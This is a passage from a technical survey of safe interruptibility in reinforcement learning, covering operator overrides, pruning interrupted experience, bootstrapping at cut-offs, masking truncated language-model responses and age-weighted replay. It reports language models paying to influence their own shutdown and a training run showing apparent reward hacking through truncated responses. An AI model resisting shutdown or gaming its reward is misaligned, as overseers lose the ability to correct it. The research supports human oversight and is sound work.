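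After training, the researchers flew each drone twice through the same simulated traffic, once with an override and once without, so that differences in traffic would not affect the comparison. They counted lost successes, which were flights that succeeded without the override but failed with it. For the standard recurrent network, the number of lost successes depended more on how the override was divided up than on its total length.

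| Overrides during the flight | Total steps overridden | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |

These figures measure how well a finished policy recovers from an override. They do not show whether overrides during training changed the policy, because every network in the comparison trained with them. Testing that would require another network trained without overrides. Conrad and colleagues also did not test whether the drone behaves differently when an override is about to begin. The training overrides started at random, so the networks had no regular schedule to learn.

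Overrides are also common in research on provably safe reinforcement learning, where a program checks every action the agent proposes. In one version, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls action replacement, the program replaces any action that fails the check with a safe one. The safe action may come from a backup controller or a person. According to *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025), action replacement performed best in a recent benchmark of such methods.

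Researchers in this field usually want the agent to learn from the overrides. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the learner stores both the rejected action, with a large negative reward, and the action that the program executed in its place, so the network learns to stop proposing actions that trigger an override. This is sensible when the rejected action would have caused an accident. But if the warehouse operator used the same method on rainy days, the robot would learn that going outside is bad, which is the bias that safe interruptibility is supposed to prevent.

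Work on shutdown has moved towards changing the reward. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained deep reinforcement learners and language models with a reward that shrinks when the agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. The aim is an agent with no preference about how long it runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the measure they use for this, called neutrality:

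−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l)

The sum runs over the possible lengths l. An agent that chooses between two lengths with equal probability scores 1, one that chooses them 90% and 10% of the time scores 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0.

A summary of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that agents trained in this way did their task better than agents with an ordinary reward, by 11% for PPO and 18% for A2C. It also reports that when language models could pay to influence when they were shut down, the training roughly halved the average probability that they did so. Qwen's fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%.

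Neutrality is a different property from safe interruptibility. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it has no reason to randomise, so it could always choose the same length and score 0 for neutrality. The researchers also changed the reward to discourage resistance, so the results do not show what an ordinary agent would learn from interruptions.

*When Users Change Their Mind* varies the timing of interruptions to web agents built on six language models. By default, the interruption comes after 60% of the steps that the same task took without one. But the models did not learn during the experiment, so it measures how well they adapt to a new request.

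No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a deep Q-learning network under overrides, varies their timing, and compares the result with the same network trained without them. The worry that El Mhamdi and colleagues raised in 2017 is therefore still largely untested.

### What a decisive experiment would vary and hold fixed

An experiment could hold θ and the interruption policy fixed and vary only when interruptions begin. For example, an operator could take over every 100 steps in one condition and with a 1% chance at each step in another. Both conditions would have about the same number of interruptions, but only the regular interruptions would be predictable.

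Comparing a few conditions would separate the possible causes.

| Comparison | What a difference in behaviour would suggest |
|---|---|
| Random overrides against none | The network is sensitive to the change in its training data |
| Regular overrides against random ones, with a clock in the input | The network uses the timing |
| A clock against no clock, with regular overrides | The clock supplies the cue |
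| A small network against a large one | Shared parameters contribute to the problem |
| Overrides with the executed action stored against the chosen action stored | The fault lies in the record |

Regular and random overrides may still lead the agent to different states. The experimenters would have to record how often each state appears in the training data. If these frequencies differ between the two conditions, they could repeat the comparison with the training samples weighted so that every state counts equally in both. Any remaining difference would be more likely to come from the timing of the overrides.

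Running two further learners would test whether the experiment can detect the effects of interruption. Ordinary Sarsa should learn to avoid the overrides, and tabular Q-learning should not. If Sarsa showed no effect, the task would be too easy or the measure too weak, and a good result for the deep network would be weak evidence that it is safely interruptible.

The networks should start from the same weights and use the same reward, exploration schedule and number of updates. They should also make the same number of choices of their own, so an interrupted agent has to train for more steps. If the operator controls 50 of every 150 steps, the agent needs 1.5 million steps to make a million choices. A replay buffer of 10,000 transitions would hold only about 6,700 from the agent's own choices, so the buffer would have to hold 15,000 transitions to include 10,000 of them.

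Freezing both policies and testing them from the same starting states without interruptions would solve Möhn's counting problem, because no episode would be cut short and no correction would be needed. The experimenters could also place the agent in the same state at different clock readings, such as 100, 50 and 10 steps before an override is due, and check whether it chooses the same action. Adding a button that disables the override for a small penalty would show whether the agent tries to avoid being overridden.

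The experimenters should fix the length of training in advance and test the agents at regular intervals, so that nobody can choose the moment when the result looks best. They should also report every seed. With about 16 seeds per condition, a standard calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the standard deviation between seeds. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability takes about 63 seeds per condition. The 15 runs that Leike and colleagues kept for each agent would therefore be enough to detect only a large effect.

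The 2016 definition requires the property to hold for every way of starting an interruption, so a fixed list of schedules could still miss a harmful one. Möhn passes on Joel Lehman's suggestion to train a second learner to decide when to interrupt the first, and to reward it for making the first behave badly. If the second learner found no harmful schedule, we would have better evidence than any fixed list could give, though not a proof.

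## Deleting interrupted experience, or keeping it and correcting the target

Pruning removes interrupted transitions or episodes from the data before the agent learns from them. This is meant to keep the agent from learning the pattern of the interruptions, but whether it works depends on what triggers them and how much data the designer deletes.

### A game in which pruning works

El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game with two agents, a and b. At each step, both agents choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Each agent is an independent learner, so it runs Q-learning on its own actions and doesn't see the other agent's. The game has one state and the discount factor is 0, so the Q-value of an action is the chance of a match. At every step, an operator tries to interrupt both agents by making agent a play 0 and agent b play 1, and each agent obeys with probability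 θ.

Suppose b currently prefers action 1. If a plays 0, it earns a reward only if b also plays 0. For this to happen, b must ignore the interruption, explore, and pick 0 at random, which has probability

(ε/2)(1 − θ)

With ε = 0.1, this is 0.05 without interruptions and 0.005 at θ = 0.9. What agent a learns about its own action therefore depends on how often the operator interrupts agent b, even though a uses a neutral learning rule and records its actions correctly. This violates the second condition of dynamic safe interruptibility.

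At θ = 0.9, b plays 1 at least 90% of the time whatever its preference, so a learns to match it by playing 1. Likewise, a plays 0 at least 90% of the time, so b learns to play 0. When the interruptions stop, a plays 1 and b plays 0, and they earn almost nothing until they relearn. In earlier work that El Mhamdi and colleagues cite, Claus and Boutilier found that uninterrupted learners end up playing an equilibrium in simple games like this one.

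The agents could avoid the problem by learning a value for every combination of actions. The entry for "both play 0" would then be 1 no matter how often either agent was interrupted. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such joint action learners have dynamic safe interruptibility if their learning rule is neutral and they explore enough. But with ten agents and five actions each, each agent's table would need almost 10 million entries for every state.

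Their solution for independent learners is a signal that tells every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted during that step. If one was, every agent discards the step. Steps on which both agents ignored the operator count as uninterrupted and are kept. On those steps b follows its own policy, so it plays 0 with probability ε/2 = 0.05 for every value of θ.

This leaves the agents with less data. At θ = 0.9, both agents ignore the operator on only 1% of steps, and with more agents, the share of steps on which all of them do is even smaller. The theorem therefore requires θ to rise slowly enough for the remaining steps to provide unlimited exploration. With two agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues' schedule is again too fast, because the guaranteed chance that both explore without interruption falls as 1/n². If ε and 1 − θ fell with the fourth root of n instead of the square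 root, that chance would fall as 1/n, which is slow enough.

### The assumption behind the theorem

The proof compares the outcomes that an agent sees in the pruned data with those it would see if nobody were ever interrupted. Let x be the state, aᵢ the agent's own action, a the combination of all the agents' actions, y the next state and r the reward. Θ is 1 if anyone was interrupted on that step and 0 otherwise. In the pruned data, the probability of an outcome is

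Σ P(y, r | x, a) P(a | x, aᵢ, Θ = 0)

where the sum runs over all combinations that include aᵢ. The first factor describes how the environment responds to the agents' actions. The second describes how the other agents act when left alone, which depends only on their own policies. Given the current Q-values, neither factor depends on θ, so the outcomes have the same probabilities as they would without interruptions.

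However, the first factor leaves out Θ, although the pruned data contain only steps with Θ = 0. This is legitimate only if

P(Θ | x, a, y, r) = P(Θ | x, a)

The equation means that once we know the state and the actions, the outcome gives us no more information about whether there was an interruption. It holds in the formal interruption scheme because each agent obeys or ignores the operator before the outcome occurs. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out in their appendix that it can fail if interruptions may happen without restriction. For example, if every transition into some state counts as interrupted, pruning removes them all, and the agent learns that it can never reach that state.

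Pruning a transition is therefore safe if its chance of being removed depends only on the state and the action. If that chance also depends on the outcome, pruning biases what the agent learns.

In the warehouse, deleting the trips that end in a rain shutdown leaves only the dry trips, which are worth 1. The robot then prefers going outside to the 0.6 it earns indoors, as the operator wants. This is correct because the robot would also have earned 1 in the rain if nobody had stopped it. But suppose rain ruins the boxes, so a wet trip is worth only 0.1. Without interruptions, going outside would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the robot should stay indoors. The estimate from the remaining data would still be 1, because the operator interrupts exactly the trips that would have gone badly.

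For a single Q-learner under overrides, deleting the forced steps only wastes data if the record shows the executed action. Deleting them also does not restore the state distribution for a neural network. If an operator keeps diverting the robot from one loading bay, the data will still lack the missed visits to that bay after the diversions are deleted.

### Deleting whole episodes

In episodic tasks, a designer might delete every episode that contains an interruption. El Mhamdi and colleagues refer to a small example that shows how this goes wrong. In the starting state s0, action a is worth γ/3 and action b is worth γ/2, so the agent should choose b. Action a leads to s1 and then to either s3 or s4. The values are consistent with s3 and s4 being equally likely, with a reward of 2/3 in s4 and none in s3.

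Now an operator interrupts the agent whenever it enters s3, and the designer deletes those episodes. In the remaining data, s1 always leads to s4. The estimated value of action a doubles to 2γ/3, and the agent switches to it. The agent then enters s3 more often, so the operator interrupts it more often.

The interruptions need not be certain to cause this. If the operator interrupts the agent in s3 with probability q, the learner keeps all the episodes that reach s4 and a share 1 − q of those that reach s3. The estimated value of a is then

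γ × (½ × ⅔) / (½ + ½(1 − q)) = γ × ⅔ / (2 − q)

This exceeds γ/2 when q is greater than 2/3. At q = 0.5 the estimate is 0.44γ, which is too high but leaves the agent's choice unchanged. At q = 0.9 it is 0.61γ, and the agent chooses wrongly. More data would not help, because each new batch of episodes has the same bias.

This interruption can be harmless or harmful, depending on whether the designer deletes only the interrupted steps or the whole episode. Deleting the episode also deletes the earlier step from s1 to s3 because of where that step led, which violates the condition for safe pruning even though the interruption itself depends only on the agent's current state. If the learner discarded only the steps taken under interruption in s3 and kept the step into s3, Q-learning would still find the correct value of γ/3, provided that it had a correct value for s3.

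Learners that use complete returns cannot drop steps from the middle of an episode, but they can weight episodes instead of deleting them. According to Armstrong's *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies*, even this can fail. If the chance that the agent follows its own policy falls as 1/(n log n) over n episodes, the estimates may never converge to the correct values, even though every possible episode occurs infinitely often. A fall of 1/log n is slow enough for the estimates to converge.

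### Keeping the transition and correcting its target

Instead of deleting an episode that an operator stopped early, the learner can keep it and bootstrap from the last state. Pardo and colleagues call this partial-episode bootstrapping. It relies on the fact that the value of a state s can be split at the point of the cut:

v(s) = E[ G + γᵏ v(s_T) ]

Here k is the number of steps until the cut, G is the discounted reward earned during those steps, and s_T is the state at the cut. The agent that earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99 collects a discounted reward of 63.4 in the 100 steps before the cut. Adding the discounted value of the state at the cut, 36.6, gives the full value of 100.

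In the deletion example, this method would keep the step into s3 and give it the estimated value of s3. The unfavourable outcome would still count, even if the operator always stopped the episode there.

Pardo and colleagues first tried the method in their Two-Goal Gridworld, where ordinary Q-learning always headed for the closest goal. With partial-episode bootstrapping, it learned to head for the goal with the larger reward from everywhere, which is the best policy if time is unlimited. The value of a cell two moves from that goal rises from about 31 to 47.5, and the value of a cell four moves away rises from about 12 to 44.6.

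They then tested neural networks trained with PPO on tasks that should continue indefinitely. Hopper and Walker, a two-legged robot, trained in episodes of at most 300 steps and ran for up to a million steps in evaluation. PPO with partial-episode bootstrapping clearly outperformed ordinary PPO, including a version trained with the usual 1,000-step limit. A Hopper agent trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, which is 5,000 times the length of its training episodes and about two hours of simulated time.

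The third task, Infinite Cube Pusher, has no natural end. The agent earns a reward of 1 each time its ball pushes a cube to a target, and the target then moves somewhere else. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, while evaluation lasted 1,000 steps. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping again did far better. All the PPO comparisons used 10 random seeds.

These experiments used fixed time limits, not operators. In principle the method also covers an operator's stop, but Pardo and colleagues note that it needs reliable value estimates, and they recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the agent explores enough to get them. Reliable estimates are harder to get when an operator stops the agent. A time limit can stop the agent anywhere, and the agent passes through most of those states at other times too. If an operator always stops it at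 the edge of a cliff, the data contain no steps from the edge, so the learner's value for the edge is a guess, and any error in it passes into the target for the preceding step.

Recent work on robot arms found that this optimism can make failures harder to detect. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) uses recorded episodes to judge how well a policy performs, and bootstraps when an episode runs out of time. A state from a timed-out episode then gets credit if it leads to a state that the learner has also seen in a successful episode. The method consistently scored best on the measure for successes and worst on the measure for failures, and the paper attributes both results to the bootstrapping. Missed failures are probably the more serious error for an operator who interrupts to prevent accidents.

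The software also has to store the right state. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of fast routines for reinforcement learning, treats a cut-off episode as a special case because the next entry in the buffer belongs to a new episode. If an operator stops a robot outdoors and restarts it indoors, the learner must use the value of the outdoor state, not that of the indoor state in the next entry.

### Timeouts in a replay buffer

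How a learner treats truncation also affects how well it can learn from old data. Pardo and colleagues argue that old transitions mislead a learner that treats timeouts as terminations, because the agent runs out of time in different places as its behaviour changes. The old data then contains endings that no longer occur.

Pardo and colleagues tested bootstrapping at timeouts on a maze-like grid from a 2017 study by Zhang and Sutton, which had found that a large replay buffer can seriously slow learning. The agent always starts in the same cell, gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and has at most 200 steps per episode. It uses tabular Q-learning and takes a random action 10% of the time. Pardo and colleagues reproduced the earlier result over 30 seeds, with performance falling quickly as the buffer grew. When the agent bootstrapped at timeouts, it learned much faster,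 and buffer size made almost no difference.

The negative rewards help explain why the timeouts did so much harm. Without discounting, a cell 30 steps from the goal is worth −30. If the learner treats a timeout there as a termination, the target is only −1, as if the agent could end the episode from that cell in one step. An untrained agent wanders and times out in many cells, and a large buffer keeps replaying those transitions long after the agent has learned to reach the goal. With bootstrapping, the target is −1 plus the current estimate for the next cell, however old the transition is.

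An operator's stops could cause the same problem, because an agent that improves will be stopped in different places or less often. The result is therefore encouraging for experience replay with interrupted learners. But it comes from a tabular learner in a deterministic grid, so it shows only that correct targets remove one cause of trouble with large buffers. It does not address the skewed state distribution that affects a neural network.

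### Answers cut off at a length limit

Developers of language models face the same choice between deleting and keeping interrupted experience when they train models to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, and a program rewards it if the answer is correct. To save computing time, developers limit the number of tokens in each response. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer, so by default it earns the same reward as a wrong one, even if the reasoning was sound. Developers can instead mask the response, a form of pruning that leaves it out of the loss so that the model learns nothing from it.

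Many developers use a method called GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same question. Each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO does not estimate the value of an unfinished response, so it cannot bootstrap where a response is cut off.

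The case for masking comes from *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and several universities. Its developers argue that penalising sound reasoning for its length confuses the model. With plain GRPO, their 32-billion-parameter model scored 30% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Masking raised the score to 36% and made training more stable. The developers added their other techniques later, so the six-point gain is from masking alone.

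DAPO later added a gradual penalty for long responses, however, which raised the score from 38% to 41%. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480 tokens, where the response is cut off. A correct response of 18,432 tokens thus earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. This gives the model feedback on length before it reaches the limit, which masking alone would not provide.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about masking. Its developers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (8K), which initially cut off around 40% of responses. They compared penalising these responses with two kinds of masking. The table below shows the advantages for a group of eight responses, of which three are correct, one is wrong and four are cut off.

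| Treatment of cut-off responses | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked, but counted in the group average | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Masked and left out of the group average | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0 |

A wrong answer is much worse for the model than no answer under the second kind of masking (bottom row). In the Skywork experiment, this masking raised the accuracy of finished responses, but it also raised the share of cut-off responses, and overall accuracy fell. The developers describe this as apparent reward hacking, in which a model improves its measured reward without doing the task better. For example, a model that finishes 60% of its responses and gets half of those right has an overall accuracy of 30%. If it finishes only 40% and gets 70% of those right, its overall accuracy drops to 28%.

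Deleting the responses that ran out of space removes the main disadvantage of writing at length. The resulting bias resembles the one in the deletion example, where deleting the episodes that reached s3 made the risky action look better. In both cases, the agent's choices help determine what gets deleted.

When the Skywork developers tested their models with a limit of 32K tokens, where few responses are cut off, all three treatments gave the same accuracy on AIME 2024. In a related run, penalising cut-off responses also shortened the average response from about 12,500 to 5,400 tokens with comparable accuracy, and the model could still learn to write longer responses in later stages. The developers therefore did not use masking in their final method.

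The length limit may explain part of the disagreement. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), from Nvidia, compared masking with penalising at four successive limits. At 8K tokens, where at first about 30% of responses were cut off, masking helped noticeably. It helped less at 16K and made almost no difference at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking did better on every test, even when both models could write up to 64K tokens after training.

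| Test | Masked, 32K allowed | Penalised, 32K allowed | Masked, 64K allowed | Penalised, 64K allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. The developers averaged each AIME score over 64 attempts and estimate that this average has a standard deviation of 0.7 points on AIME 2024, so a difference of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The difference of about 3 points on the newer coding test is more convincing. By the same estimate, an average over 32 attempts, which DAPO used, has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so DAPO's six-point gain is unlikely to be sampling noise. These estimates do not cover differences between training runs.

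*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found a similar pattern. Masking helped substantially at a limit of 8K tokens but little at 20K, where it mostly removed unproductive responses and tended to make responses longer. The limit may matter because a short one cuts off many responses that were going well, so penalizing them adds mostly noise. A response that is still unfinished at a generous limit has often gone wrong, and masking it removes a deserved penalty. But the limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Skywork found no benefit at 8K. The two teams started from different models, which may have responded differently to the same penalty.

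*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) suggests that the amount of masking matters too. It trained coding models and masked a set proportion of the cut-off responses that were neither repetitive nor had incorrect answers. With more masking, responses lengthened faster, and performance reached its first peak sooner but at a lower level. Masking 30% of the eligible responses made response length grow almost as fast as masking all of them. Masking all of them led to a rapid decline later in training, while partial masking was more stable than masking all or none and gave the best final performance.

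Masking can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which many good responses reached the limit. Masking them discarded most of each batch, and the few responses left in each group often had the same reward, which made their advantages zero. The model stopped improving, and the loss gave no sign of why. Raising the limit so that the long responses could finish solved the problem.

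In some tasks, a cut-off response contains usable results. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026) gives the model several questions at once and rewards each answer it completes before the cut. In one example, four responses contain zero, one, two and one correct answers. These responses can be compared even if all four are cut off, but masking them would remove the comparison. The paper recommends monitoring how many groups of responses contain differences in reward, because neither the average reward nor the share of cut-off responses shows whether the model has anything to learn from.

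Bootstrapping is possible in language-model training if the method includes a value estimate. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on unfinished responses by assuming that the next state, which the model has not yet generated, has the same value as the last one it reached. This is a rougher approximation than partial-episode bootstrapping, which uses the estimate for the state reached. The paper argues that the error has little effect on tokens far from where the response was cut off, because discounting reduces it.

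Cuts that do not depend on the response are easier to correct. *PS-PPO* (2026) draws a random cut-off point for each response and trains only on the tokens before it. Later tokens are kept less often, so they are given more weight when they are kept, which makes the average update the same as with complete responses. A length limit does not guarantee this, because it removes only long responses, and length is related to how hard the question is and how well the model is doing.

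Random cuts could also serve as a control in experiments. If a method stops unpromising responses early and the model learns better, the benefit might come from choosing the right responses to stop or from generating less text. Stopping the same number of responses at random would separate these two explanations. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found such a control reported for only one of the early-stopping methods it reviews, ESPO. According to the survey, nobody has yet established whether these methods work for agents whose reward is decided late in a long task.

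## Replaying experience according to the time since the last interruption

El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a remedy for neural networks in one sentence of their closing remarks. The replay mechanism would more often sample observations made long after the agents' last interruption. They call this "likely to solve" the problem of overfitting to the states into which interruptions push the agents. They give no algorithm or experiment. No later test seems to have appeared, although somebody may have tried the idea under another name.

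Pruning removes the steps on which the operator was in control. The 2017 proposal also reduces the influence of the steps just after an interruption. The agent chose its own actions on those steps, and they are recorded correctly, but without the interruption it might not have been in the same places.

### The proposal as an algorithm

With the details filled in, the proposal could work like this:

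1. The agent counts the steps since it last regained control. This count, k, returns to 0 after every override.
2. The agent stores k with each transition, as (s, a, r, s′, k).
3. The learner gives each transition a weight u(k), which rises with k.
4. The learner samples transitions in proportion to their weights and makes ordinary Q-learning updates.

The probability of drawing transition i is then

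P(i) = u(kᵢ) / Σ u(kⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole buffer. The simplest weight is a cut-off, which is 0 when k is below some number K and 1 otherwise. A gradual weight is closer to the original wording, which asks for some observations "more often than others" and not for the removal of the rest.

El Mhamdi and colleagues leave several choices open. One is how to set k, the number of steps since the last interruption, before any interruption has occurred. Starting k at 0 would make the learner neglect early states even in uninterrupted episodes, so it makes more sense to give transitions full weight until the first interruption. With several agents, k should count the steps since any of them was last interrupted. The method does not correct for truncation, because no steps follow an interruption that ends the episode.

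The count should affect only the sampling and not be an input to the network. If an operator takes over every 100 steps, the time since the last override determines the time until the next one, so a network that received the count could learn the schedule.

Replay methods often use the age of data, which is different from the time since the last interruption. For example, "freshness" in the title of *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to how recent the data are. A brand-new transition can still come one step after an interruption.

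### Why waiting could help

The two loading bays that look identical to a robot's camera can illustrate the idea. Suppose that a robot working in bay x has a 97% chance of being in x at the next step, and a robot in bay y has a 7% chance of moving to x. If p is the probability that it is in x now, the probability at the next step is

0.97p + 0.07(1 − p) = 0.07 + 0.9p

Without interruptions, p settles at 0.7, as in the original example. Subtracting 0.7 from both sides shows that each step multiplies the gap between p and 0.7 by 0.9. If an operator has just moved the robot to y, the gap is 0.7, and k steps later it is 0.7 × 0.9ᵏ. The probability that the robot is in x is therefore 0 at first, 46% after 10 steps, 61% after 20 and 69.6% after 50.

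The gap also shrinks this way in larger tasks. Under a fixed policy that can get from every state to every other and does not cycle through them with a fixed period, the gap after k steps is at most a constant times ρᵏ, for some ρ below 1. Here ρ is 0.9, so waiting 50 steps multiplies the gap by 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005.

Now suppose the operator moves the robot to y with the same small probability after every step, whichever bay the robot is in. The table shows the effect a cut-off would have. The network chooses the better action, a, only if more than 60% of its data comes from x.

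| Cut-off K | Data kept, 2% chance of interruption | Share from x | Data kept, 10% chance | Share from x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary replay) | 100% | 58% | 100% | 33% |
| 10 | 82% | 66% | 35% | 57% |
| 20 | 67% | 69% | 12% | 66% |
| 50 | 36% | 70% | 0.5% | 70% |

These calculations are illustrations, not measurements, but they show that the proposal can work. With a 2% chance of interruption, ordinary replay leads the robot to the wrong action, while a cut-off of only 10 steps corrects the choice and keeps four fifths of the data. A gradual weight of 1 − 0.9ᵏ also corrects it, raising the share from x to 64%. The uneven weights increase random error about as much as discarding 9% of the data would.

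### What waiting costs

At a 10% chance of interruption, a cut-off of 50 steps leaves 1 transition in 194. The learner could make the same number of updates by replaying those few transitions more often. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) describes a standard DQN set-up that replays each transition 8 times on average. With the 50-step cut-off, the learner would have to replay each remaining transition about 22 times at a 2% chance of interruption and about 1,550 times at 10%. A network trained so often on so few examples could easily overfit, which is the problem the proposal was supposed to solve.

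El Mhamdi and colleagues also hoped that better replay would use data more efficiently and so make up for the extra exploration that safe interruptibility requires. A strict cut-off would use data less efficiently. If an operator pressed the button at every step, which is the worst case in the tabular theorem, there would be almost no experience left to replay. With θ = 0.9, the chance of ten uninterrupted steps in a row would be one in ten billion.

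The number of usable transitions also depends on how quickly the task recovers from an interruption. If ρ were 0.99 instead of 0.9, it would take about 530 steps to reduce the gap by the same factor of 0.005. With a 2% chance of interruption per step, only about 22 transitions in a buffer of a million would come at least that long after the last interruption. The effects of some interruptions never fade, for example when the robot drops and breaks a box as the operator takes over.

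For a recurrent network, the relevant state includes the network's memory as well as its surroundings. The drone experiments of Conrad and colleagues suggest that this memory can be slow to recover after an interruption. Once the override had ended, they gave the same observations to networks from interrupted and uninterrupted flights, and the difference between the networks' memories shrank steadily. In actual flight the difference shrank much less, because the altered memory changed the drone's steering, which changed its next observations, which altered the memory again. On average over steps 15 to 60 after the override, the researchers could still recover less information about the task from the interrupted network's memory than from the uninterrupted network's.

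A designer who checked only the drone's position could therefore underestimate how long to wait. In a further test, Conrad and colleagues copied the memory of an interrupted network into an uninterrupted flight without changing the drone's position. This alone raised the collision rate by 4.6%. Their networks did not learn from a replay buffer, so the experiment did not directly test age-weighted sampling, but it shows that a cut-off of 50 steps, which is ample for the loading bays, might be too short for a network with memory.

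### Which experience survives the wait

So far, we have assumed that the chance of interruption is the same everywhere. But operators usually interrupt because of what the agent is doing, so a long uninterrupted stretch is not a typical sample of its behaviour.

Suppose that half of a robot's runs are risky. The operator interrupts these with a 10% chance at each step and never interrupts the others. Only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of the risky runs last 20 steps without an interruption, so the share of risky runs among those that do is

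(0.5 × 0.12) / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5) = 0.11

Among runs that last 50 steps, the share is about 0.5%. A learner that favours long uninterrupted stretches would train almost entirely on safe runs, and a higher cut-off would make the imbalance worse. Every record of a given state and action can still be fair, but some states almost disappear from the data. In the deletion example, the bias arose because the outcome of an action determined whether the learner kept the record.

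The two effects combine in the loading-bay example. Suppose the operator moves the robot to y with a 5% chance after each step in x and never interrupts it in y. With ordinary replay, 47% of the data come from x. Waiting longer after an interruption gives the robot time to return to x, but the longest stretches without an interruption tend to be those it has spent in y. The share from x therefore never exceeds 59%, however high the cut-off. The true share is 70% and the network needs 60% to choose correctly, so it always chooses the wrong action.

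This also makes it hard to choose K by looking at the data. A designer might plot how often the agent is in each state against k and choose K where the curves flatten, but in this example they flatten at the wrong value.

One possible correction is to weight each transition by the inverse of its chance of surviving, the same principle *PS-PPO* applies to randomly cut responses. A risky run has a 12% chance of lasting 20 steps, so each of its transitions at that point would get a weight of 1/0.12, or about 8. Risky runs would again count for half of the data. The learner would still have to wait for the drift to fade, but waiting would no longer bias the data towards safe runs.

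To calculate these weights, the designer needs to know the chance of an interruption at every step. In the formal scheme the designer knows part of this, because θ is a setting of the agent, but nobody knows exactly how likely a person is to press the button. Small errors build up over time. If the designer estimated the chance as 8% when it was really 10%, the weight after 20 steps would be 5.3 instead of 8.2, and risky runs would make up 39% of the weighted data. If the operator always interrupts in some state and the agent always obeys, no weight can help, because the data contain no uninterrupted runs from that state.

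An experiment should therefore include both random interruptions and interruptions that depend on the state. If this analysis is right, age-weighted replay should do well when interruptions are random and poorly when they depend on the state. A control learner should train on the same number of randomly chosen transitions, because having less data could by itself change the result.

### Importance weights in prioritised replay

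The algorithm above resembles prioritised replay, which favours transitions on which the network has made a large error. Schaul and colleagues give each transition a priority pᵢ, such as the size of its last error plus a small constant, and sample it with probability

P(i) = pᵢᵅ / Σ pⱼᵅ

The exponent α sets how strongly the priorities affect sampling, and α = 0 gives uniform sampling. DQN with prioritised replay did better than DQN with uniform replay on 41 of 49 Atari games.

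Schaul and colleagues point out that this sampling introduces a bias, because it changes the distribution of the training data and therefore the values to which the estimates converge. They correct it by multiplying each update by an importance weight, where N is the number of transitions in the buffer:

wᵢ = (1 / (N P(i)))ᵝ

When β = 1, a transition that the learner draws twice as often as under uniform sampling counts half as much each time, so its total influence is the same as it would have been without priorities. Schaul and colleagues gradually raise β to 1 during training because they expect the bias to matter most near the end.

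This correction would defeat the purpose of age-weighted replay. Uniform sampling reproduces the distribution in the buffer, which the interruptions have distorted. If a designer replaced the error with k in existing prioritised-replay software and changed nothing else, the importance weights would gradually cancel the age weighting, and by the end of training the network would again be learning from the interrupted distribution.

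A designer could combine the two methods by sampling according to error and multiplying each update by u(kᵢ)/P(i), scaled to a convenient size. This removes the bias caused by sampling large errors more often, while keeping the intended preference for transitions that occur long after an interruption.

### Estimating the difference between two sets of data

The count k is only an indirect sign of whether a transition is typical of uninterrupted behaviour. A more direct method estimates how common each state-action pair would be under the desired distribution, relative to how common it is in the buffer. *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights* by Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2020) does this for training without interruptions.

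Sinha and colleagues keep two replay buffers. The large, "slow" buffer contains experience from many past policies, while the small, "fast" one contains only very recent experience. A separate network learns to estimate the ratio of the fast buffer's distribution to the slow buffer's. If a state and action make up 2% of the fast buffer and 1% of the slow one, the ratio is 2. The learner samples from the slow buffer and multiplies each update to the Q-values by a smoothed version of this ratio. Sinha and colleagues added the method to two actor-critic algorithms, which learn a policy and its values together. It needed less experience than other weighting methods on four of five simulated control tasks with one algorithm and on all five with the other.

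Sinha and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to aim for the policy's own distribution. In the tabular proof, replacing every value with its average target multiplies the largest error by at most γ. They state that, for a fixed policy, the same holds for the root-mean-square error, but only if the mean in that error weights each state and action by how often the policy encounters it. With other weights, the error might shrink less or even grow, as it can in the two-state example of divergence.

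The theorem holds for the long-run share of time that the policy spends in each state. Sinha and colleagues define the weights slightly differently, by discounting later steps, and for that definition the guaranteed factor is only √γ, or 0.95 when γ = 0.9. The theorem also does not apply directly to Q-learning, because it concerns a fixed policy.

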